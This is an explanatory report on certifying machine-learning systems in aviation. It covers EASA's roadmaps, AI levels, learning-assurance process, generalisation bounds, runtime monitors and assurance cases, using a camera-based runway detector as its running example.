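Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, argue that three questions must be answered about any safety-critical system: whether it is suitable, what drives its decisions, and whether it withstands errors and attacks. The second question matters because engineers can test only a sample of airports. If they know that a detector uses the markings and edge lights, they have a reason to expect it to work at an airport they haven't tested. A high test score alone doesn't give them that reason, because a detector that relies on the mown grass could also score well.

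The reply is that if engineers have proved that a braking estimate is never too short anywhere in the domain, the internal values that produced it make no difference to safety. Monitoring during flight can cover some of what proofs leave out. Redon describes monitors that check whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain, whether the input resembles the training data, whether somebody is attacking the model, whether the model is in a stable region, and whether successive outputs are consistent. An alarm can trigger the kind of fallback Durand described.

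This reply is strong for surrogates, because engineers can write down what "safe" means for them. It is much weaker for the runway detector, for which engineers can't define "safe", just as they can't write the low-level requirements. Monitors also raise false alarms, which add up over an hour as a detector's misses do, and Redon himself asked how to balance monitoring against availability. A monitor also wouldn't detect the mown-grass problem at European airports, because every image there resembles the training data and the detector's answers are all correct.

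Explanations are therefore still useful during development for finding faults, but not as evidence that there are none. Verification can also help find faults. In MLEAP's heartbeat test, an unusually unstable answer led the partners to a wrong label in the data.

### Rules written by people and models learned from data

Redon ended by comparing the two approaches. He rated hand-written rules higher for guarantees and ease of certification, and learned models higher for performance.

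Collision avoidance is a good test because a full table of correct advice exists, computed in advance by an optimisation method. Even a heavily reduced version of the table exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB of memory. Networks can compress the table, but MLEAP's did not reach the required 100% agreement with it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) pairs a network with a small table of the entries it gets wrong. On simplified versions of the system, the network alone reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the pair gave the right advice at every grid point. Together they were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The guarantee does not extend to positions between the grid points, and the full system is up to 10,000 times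 larger than the simplified one.

In this case the learned model took up less space but did not give better advice, and engineers recovered the guarantee because they could check every answer against the table. Braking distance is similar, since the network is faster and smaller than the physical model but its accuracy is still judged against that model. Redon's comparison fits the runway detector better. Engineers could write rules for finding bright parallel lines and trace each rule to a requirement, but that would guarantee only that the program follows its rules, and it could still fail on a wet runway or a straight road.

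## How his record compares with EASA's roadmap and Confiance.ai

EASA already had its first AI roadmap when Brunessaux gave his talk in October 2020. An internal task force formed in October 2018 had produced it in February 2020, and it concentrated on machine learning. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) added statistical methods, hybrids and symbolic AI, the field of Brunessaux's 2010 work on ontologies. EASA explained that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based systems because of aviation's safety standards.

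The roadmaps set the direction, and a series of concept papers gives the detail. The first, in December 2021, covered AI that assists a human. Issue 2, in March 2024, added AI that works in a team with a human, and a proposed Issue 3 followed in June 2026.

### How much authority passes to the machine

EASA sorts applications into levels by who makes decisions and who carries them out. The table applies these levels to the runway detector and gives the 2023 roadmap's expected dates for introducing each level, mainly in airliners and air traffic control. EASA described the dates as industry predictions, not targets.

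| AI level | Who decides and acts | Runway detector | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The human decides and acts, with information or suggestions from the system | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display | 2025 |
| 2: human-AI teaming | The system can choose and carry out actions, and the human oversees it and can override it at any time | Steers the approach while the pilot watches | About 2035 |
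| 3: advanced automation | The system has full authority, with a human monitoring remotely (3A) or not involved (3B) | Lands a drone with no pilot on board | 2035 to 2050 |

These AI levels are separate from software levels A to E, which are based on the harm an error could do. A detector that only draws an outline is at AI level 1, but in fog a wrong outline could still cause a crew to fly into the ground. EASA bases its requirements on both scales.

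In Issue 2, EASA said that it would at first limit models trained on labelled examples to software level C or below, the same limit as in the first issue of ED-324. For models that learn from unlabelled data, the limit is level D. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower software level because an independent component backs it up, but EASA doesn't yet allow this for components that contain an ML model. A safeguard around the runway detector may therefore make the aircraft safer without reducing the evidence that EASA expects for the detector.

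Brunessaux's slide sorts AI by technique, but the same vision model could draw an outline for a pilot or land a drone alone. Unlike the slide, EASA's two scales distinguish between these uses.

EASA's levels also show how far apart the ambitions in his 2020 article with Redon were. The roadmap treats single-pilot airliners as a level 2 application, expected around 2035, while autonomous flight in cities belongs to level 3. In 2023, EASA thought that available technology fell short of what autonomy would require and that full autonomy would most probably come after 2050, although it noted that drone makers wanted to move faster.

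### The ethics guidelines in EASA's framework

Brunessaux's clearest connection to EASA's roadmap is his membership of the AI HLEG expert group. The group's final 2019 guidelines reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, and EASA built them into the first of its framework's four "building blocks".

The first block, trustworthiness analysis, requires the applicant to describe the application and assess its safety, security and ethics. Every application needs the full analysis. The second block, AI assurance, covers how engineers build and check the system and record its behaviour. The third covers human factors, including the information the system gives its users and how they work with it. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains when engineers cannot understand or verify the model as fully as they should.

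For the ethics assessment, EASA adapted the group's self-assessment questions to aviation. It drew two objectives from the questions on work and skills. The applicant should identify the new skills users need and assess whether users will lose old ones. For example, a pilot who always relies on a runway detector may get out of practice at finding the runway by eye. EASA left the wider questions about society and democracy to other authorities.

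Aviation applicants therefore have to answer questions that draw on the guidelines Brunessaux helped draft, although it is not known which questions, if any, he shaped.

The fourth block is closer to the 2020 article, in which Redon and Brunessaux called for new "architectures" as well as new methods. In *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* (2023), Monzon Diaz, a certification expert in Brunessaux's division, gives real-time monitoring with recovery through a conventional backup as an example of such mitigation. By then, the division's public account of certification had become much more specific than the 2020 slides. A human is not automatically an adequate backup. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asked whether the person's expected role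 is realistic in abnormal conditions.

### Learning assurance, step by step

Learning assurance is EASA's response to the loss of traceability between requirements and code. It is planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, generalises and is robust. The 2021 definition, which Monzon Diaz quotes, required sufficient generalisation and robustness "guarantees", but by 2024 EASA had changed the word to "capabilities". Redon and Brunessaux had also written of guaranteeing trustworthy AI, and EASA's change suggests that such guarantees are difficult to give.

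The process has the same W shape as the lifecycle in ED-324. The first descent begins with requirements for the part of the system that contains the model. For the runway detector, these cover accuracy, security, the detection of unfamiliar images and the recording of data in flight. Engineers also define the operational design domain (ODD), which may need to include camera properties such as blur and contrast as well as weather and distance. They may make the ODD narrower than the whole system's operating conditions if the model performs well in only some of them.

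Engineers next collect, label and clean images, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. To check that the images cover the ODD, they can divide it into boxes, one for each combination of conditions. For example, three bands of distance, four of visibility and five of sun angle make 60 boxes, and a box with no images means that a combination is missing. The method works only for conditions that engineers have listed, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

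Before training, the team chooses the type of model and the measure of error that training will reduce, and states what performance it expects. It must confirm that the model will not go on learning in service. It must also provide a generalisation bound. EASA gives this classical example, in which the gap is between measured and true error:

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted risk that the bound is false, and d, the VC dimension, measures how many patterns the chosen family of models can fit. With d = 100, 10,000 images and a 5% risk, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. For an image network with d = 1,000,000, the gap could be as large as 55 points even with ten million images, and reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion.

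EASA therefore suggests bounds based on the test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. By a standard calculation (Hoeffding's inequality), 10,000 independent test images are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This bound is far more useful, but a margin of 1.2 points is still far above the failure rates allowed for the most critical functions.

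The team trains a model, measures it on the validation set, changes the settings and repeats this until the result is good enough. It then uses the test set, which it has kept apart, to check accuracy, stability under ordinary noise and robustness to fog, snow and deliberate attack. If the detector fails and the team corrects it, the old test set may no longer be valid, because the team has used it to improve the model. The team may have to collect a new one. This is easy for a surrogate such as the braking-distance network, since EASA accepts test data generated entirely by the detailed physical model, but for a runway detector it could mean another flight campaign.

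In the second half of the W, engineers move the frozen model to the aircraft's computer and repeat the tests to show that the transfer has not harmed its behaviour. Finally, they review the verification itself, including whether they have evaluated the model across all pairs of ODD parameters.

Testing pairs of settings makes the work manageable. Ten conditions with five settings each give almost ten million combinations but only 1,125 pairs, and one image covers 45 of those pairs. However, a detector that copes with a wet runway in low sun, and with snow banks in low sun, might still fail when all three occur together.

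The problem that Redon and Brunessaux, two Airbus experts, called open in 2020 is now better organised but still unsolved. EASA's process is much more definite than their call for new methods because it names the objectives and the order of the work, but it often leaves the methods to the applicant. Monzon Diaz wrote in 2023 that the concrete techniques for showing compliance were still to come. In 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* still found no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

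### From guidance to rules

A concept paper is not binding by itself, but EASA can make it binding in a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that the existing rules do not cover. EASA published its first special condition for ML in April 2022, for small aeroplanes, which prescribed the guidance for level 1 applications. By May 2023, level 1 applications in general aviation were going through certification.

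EASA is developing permanent rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The 2023 roadmap planned a common set of AI requirements for authorities, organisations and systems, which would then be adjusted for each field of aviation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. These respond to the EU's AI Act, which requires future aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026), a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate the general framework into the regulations for each field. In September, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency was moving towards these field-specific requirements.

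The proposed Issue 3 extends the technical guidance to level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August 2026 and described it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. It covers applications such as robotics and swarming, which Brunessaux had listed under "Decision making, including Autonomy" in his talk almost six years earlier. Guidance on a technique still falls short of approval to fly it. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides of November 2025, shows the agency's consolidation phase running until 2027.

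### KIEZ4-0, Confiance.ai and the Airbus programmes

Two later Airbus accounts do not mention KIEZ4-0, the German project that Brunessaux gave as his example of work on certification. Monzon Diaz's survey of the European work on certifying AI covers EASA's papers, the special condition and the future industry standard. Romaric Redon and Bruno Carron, who described AI at Airbus in AfIA's *Bulletin No 117* (2022), mention the German aviation research programme LuFo but not the project. Both accounts are short overviews, so the omission does not show that KIEZ4-0 failed, but it does mean that the slide's one concrete example adds little to what is known of the division's methods.

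Confiance.ai, a French programme for trustworthy AI in critical systems, is much better known. It began in January 2021 with €45 million and 13 founding members, and finished in September 2024. Brunessaux gave his talk three months before it began, so his slides could not have described its work. His link to the programme is through his employer, Airbus, which was a founding member.

Redon and Carron explain how Airbus saw research, engineering tools and the standard fitting together. The Toulouse institute ANITI and the DEEL project, both of which Redon and Brunessaux had named in 2020, supply new methods for making algorithms correct, fair and robust. Confiance.ai was to integrate such methods into a development environment for engineers designing critical systems. WG-114 was writing the standard against which manufacturers could then present their evidence. For example, a method for proving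 a network robust might start in a laboratory, become a tool in that environment, and end as an accepted way of meeting an objective in the standard.

The 2022 article repeats the three "world firsts" from the 2020 article but covers safety in more detail. Redon and Carron call the safe introduction of AI in critical systems "the number one priority". They admit that most of their examples run on the ground and describe AI on board as one of the next frontiers. Among Airbus's open-source contributions they list Decomon, a tool for proving how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Brunessaux is neither an author of the article nor one of the three Airbus experts it lists, so the added detail is not evidence of his views.

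Confiance.ai's main results include an end-to-end method for developing ML systems, from defining the need through data, training and verification to operation. Its stages are largely the same as those of EASA's W-shaped process, but it is meant for several industries, and Confiance.ai's founders also included the car maker Renault and the electronics company Thales. A manufacturer can use such a method to organise its work but must still meet the aviation authority's objectives.

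The programme also worked with assurance cases, which are structured arguments that divide a claim into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. For the runway detector, the top claim might be that it is safe to use on approaches in daylight. The smaller claims would be that the images cover the ODD, that the model finds the runway often enough, that a monitor detects unfamiliar images, and that the crew can go around in time after an alarm. If the only evidence for the monitor comes from dry runways, a reviewer can see that the claim about the monitor is weakly supported.

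This is useful where no single test or proof is enough, because it makes engineers state how the pieces combine. But a tidy argument can omit a hazard that nobody thought of, and the authority still has to decide how much evidence each claim needs. The European Trustworthy AI Association and the CSIA project, which dates from 2026, continue the programme's work.

Brunessaux agrees with these programmes on the need for new methods, shared standards and cooperation between companies, researchers and authorities. His record contains no counterpart to the W-shaped process or to an assurance case. This is partly because EASA published its first detailed guidance only in December 2021. But the first roadmap already included learning assurance and explainability, and neither appears in his slides.

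### Who certifies the division's aircraft

EASA's rules would apply to only some of what Brunessaux's division builds. The EU's basic aviation regulation excludes aircraft while they carry out military activities for a member state, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. National military authorities decide whether a combat aircraft or an armed drone may fly, and they can use EASA's methods or set their own.

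Some aircraft need both civil and military approval. The division's A400M transport has a civil type certificate, issued by EASA in 2013, and military approvals for its military functions. If Airbus added a runway detector to the civil design, EASA would have to approve the change. Military authorities would be responsible for a model that helps the same aircraft drop cargo over a battlefield. Redon and Carron wrote that Airbus was working with civil, space and defence regulators to adapt existing standards to ML, which makes sense if the company wants to avoid having to prove the same model safe in several different ways.

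However, civil evidence may not transfer easily to military use. Redon and Carron's examples include learning "more efficient combat strategies", for which EASA has no safety objectives. Conditions differ even for shared functions such as landing by camera. A test on 10,000 images supports a claim about service only if conditions in service resemble those in the test, and an enemy can deliberately change them, for example by painting a false runway or covering the real one with smoke. Civil guidance includes tests against attackers, but a military authority has to treat an attack as a normal condition of use.
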